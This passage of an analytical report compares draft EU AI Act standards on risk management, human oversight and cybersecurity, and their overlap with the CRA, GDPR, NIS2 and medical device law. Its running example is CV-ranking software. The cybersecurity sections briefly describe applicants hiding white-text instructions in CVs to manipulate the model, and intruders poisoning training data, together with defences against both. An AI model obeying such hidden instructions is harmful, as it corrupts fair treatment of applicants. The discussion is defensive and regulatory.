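- *Reaction timeframe.* If the software sends rejections at six in the evening and the recruiter reviews the ranking the next morning, the review comes too late.
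- *Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention.* This would matter for an agent that balances an electricity grid. The heading doesn't reveal whether the provider must then add other safeguards or may simply explain why nobody can intervene.
- *Overload and conflict.* A recruiter with 400 applications and 40 minutes is overloaded, and one whose manager wants the vacancy filled by Friday may have a conflict.
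- *Selection and documentation of measures*, and *review of oversight assignments.* These should make it harder to name an overseer once and forget about it.

The draft then sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. The vendor could use retrospective review for a sample of low-ranked CVs, and alerts to prompt intervention when the software cannot read a scan. Continuous monitoring makes little sense for a ranking that takes four seconds to produce.

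Clause 5.4 may prove to be the most important link. It covers measures that the provider specifies but the deployer carries out, and its subclause titled "Limitations on residual risk" suggests a limit on how much risk a vendor may leave for employers to handle. Suppose that, after retraining, the software still denies interviews to 10 in every 1,000 well-qualified applicants, and the vendor assumes in its risk assessment that a second recruiter at the employer will get nine of them interviews. A strict limit would rule this out, because the vendor controls neither that recruiter's hiring nor their workload, while a weak limit might require only a sentence in the instructions.

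The standard could not fix the employer's staffing directly. According to its scope statement, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

Clause 5.5.2 covers testing for automation bias, which is welcome because the list of checks that Buscemi and colleagues compiled for assessors had none on that subject. But the page numbers in the contents list show that all of clause 5.5, on automation bias and human factors, takes up less than a page, while the clause on remote biometric identification takes up about two.

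A good test would be hard to describe in so little space. The vendor would need to know what kinds of error to plant in the rankings, how many recruiters to test, how long to give them and what share of the errors they must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) suggests why such details are difficult to standardise. It argues that assessors can check documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy against standards and quality thresholds, but that these traditional methods do not easily fit the requirement that oversight be effective. That is a reason for caution about a universal pass mark, but a standard could still include the method by prescribing planted errors and a minimum sample, and let the required catch rate depend on the risk.

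### How the cybersecurity draft connects to risk management

The cybersecurity draft takes a provider through a sequence of steps, which for hidden text in CVs might go as follows:

1. Describe the circumstances: anyone on the internet can upload a CV.
2. Identify vulnerabilities: the language model doesn't reliably separate the vendor's instructions from the applicant's text.
3. Identify threats: an applicant hides an instruction in white letters.
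4. Determine which risks are relevant.
5. Select measures, such as scoring only the visible text.
6. Test them, and repeat the tests at certain points in the system's life.

The link to the rest of the vendor's work comes at the end of step 4, in clause 9.3, "Risk acceptance and linkage to AI system risk control measures". This clause is also short, and starts on the same page as the long list of measures that follows it.

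CEN-CENELEC state in the introduction to the cybersecurity standard that it sets up no separate risk management system. Its methods produce findings that "can be considered within the overall AI system risk management process". In standards, "can" expresses a possibility and "shall" a requirement. If clause 9.3 is no stricter than the introduction, a vendor's security team could complete all six steps, file the results and never show them to the people who judge the residual risk. The vendor could then follow the cybersecurity standard and still breach Article 9 by ignoring a foreseeable risk to applicants.

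The direct connection between security and oversight looks even weaker. The cybersecurity draft expressly does not replace requirements on human oversight, and no heading in the oversight draft mentions cybersecurity. Each choice could be sensible by itself, but together they might leave nobody with instructions to protect the recruiter's alerts and stop button from an intruder. Annex D of the cybersecurity draft, a binding part that covers AI-specific assets, would be a natural place to name these tools.

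### Two definitions of risk

The risk management draft keeps the AI Act's definition of risk, based on the probability and severity of harm, and applies it to health, safety and fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC add that damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts when it can affect those interests. They also say that the draft is not for managing risks faced by organisations.

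The cybersecurity draft contains the Act's definition too, but it also defines "cybersecurity risk" as the potential for loss or disruption from an incident that affects an AI system, expressed as a combination of its size and probability. A note links the term to threats that exploit a weakness and "thereby cause harm to an organization". The drafters adapted the definition from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and took the note's idea from an international standard on information security.

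The two definitions can put the same attacks in opposite order. In this illustration, the vendor considers two possible attacks over the next year.

| | Ransomware stops the service for two days | An intruder poisons the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 5% |
| Loss to the vendor if it happens | EUR 400,000 | EUR 20,000 |
| Applicants who wrongly lose an interview if it happens | 0 | 600 |
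| Expected loss to the vendor | EUR 40,000 | EUR 1,000 |
| Expected number of applicants harmed | 0 | 30 |

Ransomware is 40 times as serious as poisoning when measured by the vendor's losses, but poisoning is the only one of the two that matters when measuring harm to applicants. A security team used to measuring the vendor's losses would spend its budget on backups, while a colleague responsible for Article 9 would want better checks on the training data.

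The difference would matter little if the vendor converted its results before deciding anything. But the vendor decides which cybersecurity risks are relevant under clause 9.2, before it turns to acceptance and the link to risk control under clause 9.3. If it judged relevance by its own losses, it might drop the poisoning attack, a loss of EUR 1,000 a year, and never assess it under clause 9.3, which connects the two standards.

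The introduction to the cybersecurity draft does recognise that attacks can harm health, safety and fundamental rights, and a note to the definition of risk warns that EU laws define the term differently. Many companies also have to manage both kinds of risk, so having a name for each is useful. The finished standard could solve most of the problem with one sentence requiring providers to use the Act's definition whenever they decide whether a risk is relevant or acceptable.

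Other terms cause similar but smaller problems. In the risk management draft, "risk control" is the whole stage in which a provider reduces risks, beginning with design. In the cybersecurity draft, a "control" is a measure that limits the consequences of an attack, one of five types alongside measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks. A cybersecurity "incident" includes an event that only has the potential to compromise the system, so the security team would record many incidents that are not "serious incidents" under the Act.

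### References to the wrong document

A standard can make parts of another standard compulsory through a normative reference. The risk management draft has only one, to prEN 18229-1, listed under the title "Logging, transparency and human oversight". Read literally, this would be a strong link, because anyone who followed the risk management standard would also have to follow the relevant rules on oversight.

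But Part 1 no longer covers oversight. JTC 21 divided its subject matter in the first half of 2026:

- In February, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from a German association of electrical engineers, still expected Part 1 to contain the methods for oversight, which it called a mandatory risk control.
- On 11 March, Serbia's standards institute registered a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight, as ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records.
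- In May, Part 1 went out for comment with the title "Logging".
- By August, the title of Part 3 had shrunk to "Human oversight".

The risk management draft, also from May, kept the old title. If the final version is not corrected, a vendor that follows it exactly will have to comply with the standard on logs but will not have to consult the one on oversight. This is probably an editing error, and adding a reference to Part 3 would easily fix it. For now, clause 5.2 of the oversight draft links oversight to risk management, but the risk management draft does not list the oversight standard among its references.

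Logging is better connected to the other duties. The draft of Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) makes normative references to the standards on risk management and quality management. Its headings touch on all three duties: events that help to analyse hazardous situations, events that help deployers to monitor the system, and the protection of the logs. However, the heading on recording the people involved in a review appears only in the clause on remote biometric identification, so the vendor may have to decide for itself to log what recruiters do.

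The cybersecurity draft has no normative references. It leaves conventional IT security to other standards but does not require anyone to follow them. An attacker might, for example, guess a recruiter's password and move a friend to the top of the ranking. That weakness has nothing to do with the AI model, so the vendor will need other evidence that its login system is secure. The narrow scope avoids repeating what good IT security standards already contain, but it makes the presumption of conformity unlikely to cover everything a court might include in Article 15(5).

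The October 2025 quality management draft also contains an outdated reference. It refers readers to Annex F of the risk management draft for more on fundamental rights, but by May 2026 that material was in Annex C and there was no Annex F. Such slips are normal when several groups write at the same time, and they are one reason standards bodies ask for comments.

No later draft appears to have changed the definitions, the scope or the references. CEN-CENELEC's German member published the German edition of the risk management draft on 11 September, and it contains the May text in German and English.

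### Who decides what is acceptable?

The risk management draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its headings describe a process in which management adopts a policy and the provider derives criteria for each residual risk and for all residual risks together. Annexes give advice on fundamental rights and on the evidence behind the criteria.

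A single number would not suit every kind of product, and ISO 14971, the established standard for medical devices, also lets the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable. But for many medical devices a notified body examines the manufacturer's reasoning before sale, and no outside body does this for hiring software. One vendor might accept 4 lost interviews per 1,000 well-qualified applicants, while another might accept 20. Both criteria are objective in the sense that anybody can check whether the software meets them, and both vendors might follow the standard correctly.

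The draft puts some outside pressure on the provider by requiring it to consider the state of the art when judging whether a system is suitable for the market. If most competing products lose 5 interviews per 1,000, a vendor will struggle to defend losing 20. "State of the art" covers generally accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research, so the vendor need not adopt every new defence against hidden text as soon as it is published.

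An annex to the quality management draft recommends, but does not require, that providers consult people whom a system may harm, such as job applicants, or organisations that represent them. This includes consulting them about the criteria for acceptable risk. The same draft quotes a definition of "verification" from an earlier version of the risk management draft. A note to that definition suggests such consultation, real-world tests and review by independent experts as ways to check measures that protect fundamental rights. The May 2026 version of the risk management draft drops the note from the definition, though its requirements may mention consultation elsewhere.

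Decisions about acceptable risk are also split between the drafts. The cybersecurity draft has clauses on risk acceptance and on acceptance criteria for tests, and the oversight draft sets limits on residual risk. Suppose the vendor allows 4 lost interviews per 1,000 applicants from attacks, 4 from ordinary errors and 4 from mistakes by recruiters. Each team can meet its target while the total reaches 12, which is too many if the vendor set an overall limit of 10. Applying the risk management draft's separate clause on overall residual risk should reveal this problem, but only if all three teams count lost interviews. If the security team reports its results in euros, the vendor can't add them to the other teams' counts.

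### How far along are the standards?

| Standard | Subject | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited; applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry from May; German comment period ended 11 November |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry from 7 May |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry from 28 May |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German comment period ended 7 October |
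| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | In preparation |

In a public enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments and vote on the draft. Finland's comment period for the risk management draft ran from 10 May to 9 July, according to SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026), whereas Germany's began only in September. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published results from any of the enquiries on risk management, oversight or cybersecurity. In one example of the delays, the cybersecurity draft went to enquiry more than eight months after its deadline of 27 August 2025, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026).

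EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to citation. At the same pace, the Official Journal would cite the standards on risk management and cybersecurity in about May 2027 and the one on oversight in August 2027, four months before the rules apply to hiring software. A vendor that needs to retrain a model, redesign the recruiter's screen and run a trial with real recruiters can hardly wait that long, so it has to begin with the drafts and correct its work later.

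The quality management draft refers providers to prEN 18229-2 for methods of testing accuracy and robustness. Separate standards will describe how to evaluate systems that process language (prEN ISO/IEC 23282) and images (prEN 18281). The first would suit software that reads CVs. Because robustness and cybersecurity will have different standards, the vendor may have to test the same file with invisible text under both.

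### Guidelines from the Commission and from Spain

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. The Commission appears not to have published them as of early December 2026. The guidelines will not create a presumption of conformity, but the Commission could use them to address questions that no single standard is well placed to resolve, such as whether a provider may use its risk assessment to justify weaker oversight. It could also specify which definition of risk governs a decision under Article 15(5).

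AESIA, the Spanish agency, has already published guides that, like the standards, treat the duties separately. Its *Human oversight guideline* sets out measures for Article 14, and another guide covers cybersecurity. The guideline uses the June 2024 text of the Act, but this matters little because the AI Omnibus left Article 14 unchanged.

AESIA connects the duties in its individual recommendations. For example, its security advice on restricting access to the control panel and arranging replacements for key staff also protects human oversight. This advice appears more concrete than the linking clauses in the draft standards, judging by the clauses' headings. A vendor of hiring systems could use the recommendations as a checklist for now, but it would still have to prove that its system complies.

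### The dispute over how the standards are made

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the late AI standards. The measures allowed JTC 21's standards to skip the usual formal vote and go straight to publication after a successful enquiry. They also allowed small groups of experts to finish the most delayed drafts.

The formal vote lets national standards bodies accept or reject a text after the committee has dealt with the comments. Without this vote, nobody outside the committee approves the corrected version. Small drafting groups raise a similar concern, because a few experts cannot represent the same range of views as a large committee meeting. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation ETUC, reports around 200 registrations for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen that November.

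The argument for the fast track is that it keeps the enquiry, with its public comments and national votes, and that a perfect standard in 2029 would be useless to a company that has to comply in 2027. This is convincing for small corrections, such as updating a title, but less so for a change in the definition of risk, which could alter what every provider has to measure. JTC 21 did not need the fast track for quality management, since CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for EN 18286 records a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026.

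The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, summarises a complaint that the Commission has not made CEN and CENELEC disclose who sits on JTC 21 and whose interests they represent. The minutes are not public either, and the complainant says that big technology companies dominate the work.

The European Commission replied that the standards bodies develop standards at its request, and that it reviews each one and cites it only after a positive assessment. This answers the worry that companies could write their own rules unchecked, but because the review takes place at the end of the process, it does not help an outsider find out why a note on consulting affected people has disappeared.

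The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, did not think the matter was clear. In a letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho (2026) asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents. On 27 November, she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

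Cost is another obstacle for outsiders. DIN charges at least EUR 173.40 for the risk management draft, and its catalogue lists the oversight draft at EUR 105.20. A small group that represents disabled job applicants would pay almost EUR 280 for these editions before it could compare the two. Anjinho's letter refers to a judgment of 5 March 2024 in which the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. But that case concerned finished standards, and outsiders need access earlier, while they can still comment on the draft.

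The Commission could still correct some of the mismatches in its review. EU standardisation law allows it to cite a standard with restrictions, so it could, for example, accept the cybersecurity standard on condition that providers judge risks by the harm to people rather than by their own losses.

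## How do other EU laws add to or replace these duties?

Other EU laws also apply to many high-risk AI systems, and some overlap with Articles 9, 14 and 15. A law can *replace* a check, so that proof of compliance with it also counts under the AI Act. It can let companies *merge* procedures, for example by keeping one risk file for both laws. Or it can *add* duties.

| Law | Effect on the three duties | Does it apply to the CV-ranking software? |
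|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Can replace separate proof of cybersecurity | Yes, if employers install the software; generally not if the vendor offers it only as an online service |
| Medical device regulations | Let manufacturers merge files and procedures | No |
| Machinery Regulation | Will contain its own version of the duties | No |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Adds duties, mainly for the employer | Yes |
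| NIS2 Directive | Adds cybersecurity duties for organisations | Only if it covers the vendor or the employer |

### Replacing a check: the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for hardware and software products. Under Article 12, in the text on EUR-Lex, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act on three conditions:

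1. The product meets the CRA's essential security requirements, such as protection against unauthorised access.
2. The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the CRA's requirements, for instance on security updates.
3. The manufacturer demonstrates, in the declaration of conformity it issues under the CRA, that the product achieves the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

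Because of the last condition, Article 12 saves the vendor a second proof of compliance, but not the work needed to comply. The vendor still has to show that its software resists poisoned training data and instructions hidden in CVs, because a secure login page and timely updates aren't enough to satisfy Article 15.

The AI Omnibus repeats the rule in a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act. According to recital 19 of the Omnibus, this only makes the rule easier to find and does not change how the two laws interact.

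The rule does not cover accuracy, robustness or oversight. Article 12 applies "without prejudice" to the accuracy and robustness requirements, and it does not mention oversight. Software with a valid CRA declaration could still rank Polish CVs 40 places too low, misread crooked scans and give the recruiter no way to override the result.

Like the draft cybersecurity standard, the CRA defines cybersecurity risk by loss or disruption, and its Article 13(2) mentions the health and safety of *users*. Job applicants are not users of the ranking software, so a vendor that followed only these words could overlook the people most likely to suffer. But under Recital 77 of the AI Act, the assessment should also consider AI-specific attacks and, where relevant, fundamental rights. Article 13(4) of the CRA allows the vendor to make its cybersecurity assessment part of the risk assessment that another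 law requires, so the vendor can judge attacks within the AI Act's Article 9 process, where harm to applicants counts.

Under Article 12, the AI Act normally determines the assessment procedure, so the hiring vendor would check its own compliance with both laws. Products that the CRA lists as "important" or "critical" because other systems depend on them are an exception. An AI system that manages a power company's data network might be one. If the AI Act would let its provider assess it alone, the CRA's stricter procedures can still apply to the cybersecurity part, and these may involve an outside body. Under Article 7(1), those procedures do not apply to the hiring vendor merely because its product contains an important component, such as a login module.

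The CRA also requires a manufacturer to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. The manufacturer must keep each security update available for at least ten years or for the rest of the support period, whichever is longer. The AI Act sets no such minimum, so the CRA gives an employer a firmer basis for demanding a security fix in the fourth year.

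### Cybersecurity certificates

Article 42(2) of the AI Act provides another way to show that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirement. If the system has a certificate or statement of conformity from an EU cybersecurity scheme cited in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that it meets the requirement, as far as the certificate or statement covers it. A certificate for encryption and access control would therefore support only those parts of the vendor's case. The EU's first scheme mainly suits products such as chips and smart cards. If certification did not include tests for data poisoning, the vendor would still have to prove that the system meets the most AI-specific part of Article 15.

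The two routes also differ in legal strength, though the difference may be small in practice. A certificate creates a presumption, which an authority can rebut by showing that the system is insecure despite the certificate. Under the CRA, a product that meets the three conditions "shall be deemed to comply", which sounds more final, but an authority can still dispute whether the product met them.

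### Nine days apart

Article 12 of the CRA applies from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. The AI Act's requirements apply to hiring software nine days earlier, from 2 December, so during those nine days a vendor will have to prove its cybersecurity directly under Article 15 of the AI Act. For AI in regulated products, the high-risk rules start on 2 August 2028, almost eight months after the CRA begins to apply.

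The nine-day gap will matter to few companies. The start date of the CRA's reporting duties matters more, because they have applied since 11 September 2026 and cover products already on sale. A vendor must therefore still report attacks on a product that is exempt from Articles 9, 14 and 15 because it was on sale before December 2027.

### Merging procedures: medical devices

Suppose a company sells software that reads heart traces and alerts doctors to possible heart attacks. EU medical device law already requires a risk management system, tests and technical documentation. Articles 8(2) and 9(10) of the AI Act let the company build the Act's risk management, tests and documentation into the ones it already has, but they don't remove any requirement.

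The official guidance MDCG 2025-6 explains how this works. The AI Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group, both made up of national representatives, endorsed it in June 2025. It is not binding and does not represent the Commission's official position. It describes the two sets of rules as complementary and strongly encourages manufacturers to merge their procedures (MDCG, 2025).

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to a medical device through this route only if a notified body must assess it. Most devices above the lowest risk class need this assessment, but software that a hospital develops and uses only in-house under the conditions of device law does not. A hospital could therefore build its own heart-trace software without meeting Articles 9, 14 and 15, although its patients might face the same risks. MDCG acknowledges those risks and promises further guidance.

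For the commercial product, the manufacturer can combine three kinds of file:

- *Risk management.* The existing file would cover missed heart attacks. The manufacturer adds risks from biased data, weak robustness and effects on fundamental rights, and updates the whole file throughout the product's life.
- *Usability.* Device law requires manufacturers to reduce errors by users, taking their knowledge and training into account. Article 9(5) of the AI Act contains a similar rule. If 15 doctors already try out the screen in a simulation, the manufacturer can add cases in which the software is wrong and count how many errors the doctors notice. One trial then provides evidence on both usability and oversight.
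- *Security.* MDCG expects cybersecurity to form part of both risk management and quality management. The manufacturer has to consider how a security problem can become a safety problem, for instance if an intruder swaps two patients' heart traces.

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) excludes medical devices, so their manufacturers cannot use a CRA declaration to satisfy Article 15 of the AI Act. They have to prove cybersecurity in the device's own files instead. A notified body then examines those files, which does not happen for hiring software.

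MDCG treats human oversight as a possible risk control, within the usual order of priority of safe design, then protective measures, then information. But human control can also make a device less safe. For a highly autonomous surgical device, for example, MDCG advises against allowing human intervention in critical parts of an operation if that would put the patient at risk. This is compatible with the stop function in Article 14(4)(e), which has to leave the system in a safe state, so a robot that has just cut a blood vessel may have to close it before stopping.

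### When is a medical risk acceptable?

Merging the files still leaves two separate tests for acceptable risk. Medical device law weighs risks against the benefit to patients, while Article 9 of the AI Act doesn't mention benefits. The MDCG guidance applies both tests to the same product but doesn't compare them.

Suppose doctors working alone recognise 75% of heart attacks in both men and women. With the software, they recognise 95% in men and 80% in women. Both groups are better off, so the benefits may well outweigh the risks under device law. But the software has created a gap of 15 percentage points between men and women, which is a risk to the right not to suffer discrimination.

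The benefit to men can't offset that risk. Under Article 9, the manufacturer would first have to reduce the gap as far as technically feasible, perhaps by training the software on more traces from women. If some of the gap remained, the manufacturer would still have to justify selling the product. It could reasonably argue that five women in every 100 would lose a correct diagnosis if the software were withdrawn. That is a strong reason to allow the sale, but it does little to justify leaving the gap as it is.

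MDCG says that validation of a device must include checks that it does not infringe fundamental rights. The wording suggests that a device's benefits cannot justify an infringement, but the guidance does not explain how large a difference between groups must be to count as one. A careful manufacturer would record separate conclusions in its risk file on benefits and risks to health and on equal treatment, because a single overall score could hide a failure on equal treatment.

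### From merging to replacement

The Omnibus may allow product law to take precedence over parts of the AI Act. A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including some in Articles 9 to 15, where certain product safety laws offer equivalent or better protection. The overall level of protection must not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems, requirements and conditions.

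The Commission could more easily find that medical device law gives equivalent protection against ordinary software faults than against discrimination, because that law concentrates on patients' health. The Commission must also publish guidelines on Articles 8(2) and 9(10) by 1 August 2027. Neither an equivalence finding nor the guidelines would help the hiring vendor, because both concern regulated products.

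### What changed for machinery

The Omnibus goes further for machinery by moving the Machinery Regulation to Section B of Annex I, so Articles 9, 14 and 15 of the AI Act no longer apply directly to AI in machines. Only a few of the Act's provisions still do, including the classification rule in Article 6(1). The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

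A manufacturer of robot arms will then find its duties in one law. Until machinery standards for AI are available, the manufacturer can use the AI Act's standards to support a presumption of conformity. If the Commission missed the deadline, manufacturers would have neither set of AI-specific requirements, although general machine safety law would still apply.

It is unclear whether the move will preserve protection of fundamental rights. The Omnibus requires the Commission to add "health and safety requirements" that reflect the *relevant* parts of the AI Act, and to keep the level of protection consistent with it. The distinction between safety and fundamental rights may not matter much for most machines. If a robot arm's camera recognises people who are standing but misses a worker in a wheelchair, the discrimination is also a safety fault. The distinction would matter more for a machine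 that treats workers unequally without endangering anyone, for example by assigning the slowest tasks to older staff.

### What data protection law adds for applicants

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in full alongside the AI Act. The employer is normally the *controller*, which decides why and how to process applicants' data. A vendor that hosts the software is usually the *processor*, which handles the data on the employer's behalf.

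Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. An employer may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis in recruitment because few applicants feel free to refuse. If the employer relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

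A ranking of job applicants can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even when a recruiter is involved. If the recruiter opens the top 20 of 400 CVs and rejects the rest unread, the software has in effect made the decision for the other 380 applicants. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a ranking. Poor oversight under the AI Act can therefore bring an employer under stricter rules in the GDPR.

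Article 14 of the AI Act enables the recruiter to intervene, while Article 22 of the GDPR lets the applicant demand human intervention. An applicant ranked 240th could do so even if the recruiter saw nothing wrong.

The employer will probably also need a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR, which requires one when people are evaluated systematically and extensively as a basis for important decisions. Ordinary private employers have to do this even though they are exempt from the AI Act's fundamental rights assessment. The Omnibus allows a city council that needs both to refer to the data protection assessment in its fundamental rights assessment, or to include parts of it there.

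If the data protection assessment shows that a high risk would remain, Article 36 of the GDPR requires the employer to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. This is one of the few ways an outside authority could examine hiring software before it is used on real applicants. However, the employer decides whether the remaining risk is high, so an employer that overestimates how well its recruiters oversee the software will probably not consult the authority.

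Article 32 of the GDPR requires both the employer and the vendor to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. It covers an old server full of CVs that plays no part in the ranking, which Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act may not cover. It also expressly lets companies take cost into account.

Data protection law can make discrimination harder to find. To learn whether the software disadvantages disabled applicants, the vendor may need to know who is disabled, and the GDPR generally prohibits the use of such data. The Omnibus adds an exception in a new Article 4a of the AI Act, which lets vendors and employers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if synthetic or anonymous data will not do and strict safeguards are in place. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

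One safeguard bars "other parties" from receiving or accessing the data. This could cause difficulty because the employer often knows more about its applicants, while the vendor knows more about the model. If the rule prevents them from sharing the data, the employer could run a test that the vendor designed and send the vendor only the results for each group.

### What NIS2 asks of organisations

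The NIS2 Directive sets cybersecurity duties for organisations rather than products. It applies through national laws, mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors such as health, energy and digital services. A large hospital that uses the ranking software will normally be covered, while a chain of clothes shops will not. A vendor that sells the software as an online service may count as a cloud provider and so have duties under NIS2 even if it falls outside the CRA.

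Covered organisations must analyse their security risks, handle incidents, plan how to keep working after an attack, control access and check their suppliers' security. Their managers must approve and supervise these measures. The hospital should therefore ask, before buying the ranking software, how the vendor protects its training data and how quickly it fixes vulnerabilities.

The NIS2 duties support Article 15's cybersecurity requirements but do little for accuracy or human oversight. If a hospital's software discriminates without any security failure, the hospital can wrongly reject people and still comply fully with NIS2.

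### Who has to hear about an incident?

| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports to whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident, such as unlawful discrimination | Provider to the market surveillance authority | At most 15 days; sooner for deaths and some other cases |
| CRA, Article 14 | Vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting | Manufacturer to the national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix |
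| CRA, Article 14 | Severe security incident | Manufacturer to the same bodies | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report within a month of the details |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Controller to the data protection authority; also to the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours for the authority; without undue delay for the people |
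| NIS2, Article 23 | Significant incident | Covered organisation to the national response team or authority | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report within a month of the details |

The time limits generally run from when the company becomes aware of the event. Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in the ranking software at a hospital, copies the details of 50,000 applicants and alters the model so that it ranks women lower. If every threshold is met, the vendor and the hospital could have to file eight reports between them. The vendor would file three under the CRA and one under the AI Act, and the hospital three under NIS2 and one under the GDPR. The hospital may also have to write to the applicants, and the CRA requires the vendor to inform affected users, in this case the hospital.

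The reports differ because ENISA needs to know how the intruder got in, and the authority that supervises hiring software needs to know what happened to the women. But much of the timeline would be the same, and the two organisations would be writing it while still trying to stop the attack.

The CRA also covers some events that the AI Act's serious incident rule does not cover. An incident can be severe under the CRA if it is merely capable of damaging the product's ability to protect important data or functions. If the intruder favoured graduates of one college and nobody could identify a victim, the vendor might have no serious incident to report under the AI Act, but would probably have a severe incident to report under the CRA. That report would go to cybersecurity bodies, which may have little reason to ask which applicants lost out.

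Hidden instructions in CVs could also trigger a report. The CRA requires one when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. An applicant who gets the model to rank them first arguably fits that description, though an authority might decide that the legislators had a different kind of attacker in mind. The vendor would report the vulnerability, not each CV. The 24-hour deadline is short for what an employer may regard as ordinary cheating.

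Some laws already avoid duplication. Under Article 73(10) of the AI Act, a manufacturer of medical AI reports only infringements of fundamental rights as serious incidents. Medical device law has its own system for reporting deaths and injuries.

### Duplication and gaps

In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) conclude that EU digital laws are mostly reasonable on their own but together create duplicate, inconsistent or unclear duties. They expect this to hurt small companies more than multinationals, which can spread the cost of compliance over more products.

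Their examples include the two impact assessments, which differ in scope, supervision and procedure. They find that NIS2 overlaps with the AI Act especially in incident reporting and supply chains. They also say the CRA and the AI Act fit together only partially, which leaves room for different interpretations.

The AI Act's logging duty adds to the GDPR's record-keeping duty. The GDPR requires a company to record what kinds of data it processes and why, while the AI Act requires records of events, such as each ranking and any fault. An employer with excellent GDPR records could still be unable to tell which applicants a faulty update affected. Graux and colleagues call the logging and transparency duties under the two laws redundant, which goes too far for logs.

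The study also identifies three gaps. It is unclear how people can have their data corrected or deleted once it is embedded in a complex model. An applicant might ask the vendor to delete a CV from 2022, but the model may still reflect what it learned from that CV. Authorities have overlapping powers but no strong coordination, so two of them could reach different conclusions about the same system. Product safety methods are poorly suited to human rights, because the fairness of a ranking is harder to measure than the force of a robot arm.

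The committee asked how the laws interact in light of the aim of a competitive AI industry, so the study treats duplication mainly as a burden and gives less attention to the problems a second check might catch. It predates the Omnibus, which adopted one of the study's milder ideas by letting deployers reuse parts of one impact assessment in the other.

### Should the EU merge the regimes?

The best reason to merge them is that the same facts matter under several laws. If a hospital describes the ranking software, its purpose and its data three times, the descriptions will eventually contradict each other. A single file would be cheaper and probably more accurate. It would also make conflicts easier to see, such as a log that helps the vendor investigate errors but keeps applicants' data for too long.

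The argument against combining these laws is that they protect different things. NIS2 protects essential services, the GDPR protects people's data and gives them rights they can use themselves, and the AI Act covers harm from the system as a whole. In a single overall test, a strong result for network security might offset a weak one for discrimination, much as the benefit to men could hide the gap in the heart-trace example. Having separate authorities also means that one can act when another doesn't. If a market surveillance authority with few staff ignored a complaint about hiring software, a data protection authority might still pursue it.

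Most of the savings do not require a single test across all the laws. Companies could describe a system once and send one incident report to every authority that needs it, while each authority still applied its own law. Graux and colleagues recommend starting with joint guidance and mutual recognition of assessments, then making limited amendments, and consolidating the laws more broadly only in the long term. That order is sensible because merging rights is harder to reverse than merging forms.

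### The wider Digital Omnibus is not yet law

The AI Omnibus became law in July 2026, but as of early December the EU had not adopted the wider Digital Omnibus on data and cybersecurity law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations between the EU institutions were still to come.

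Parliament has been slower. Its talks paused after a dispute within its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy.

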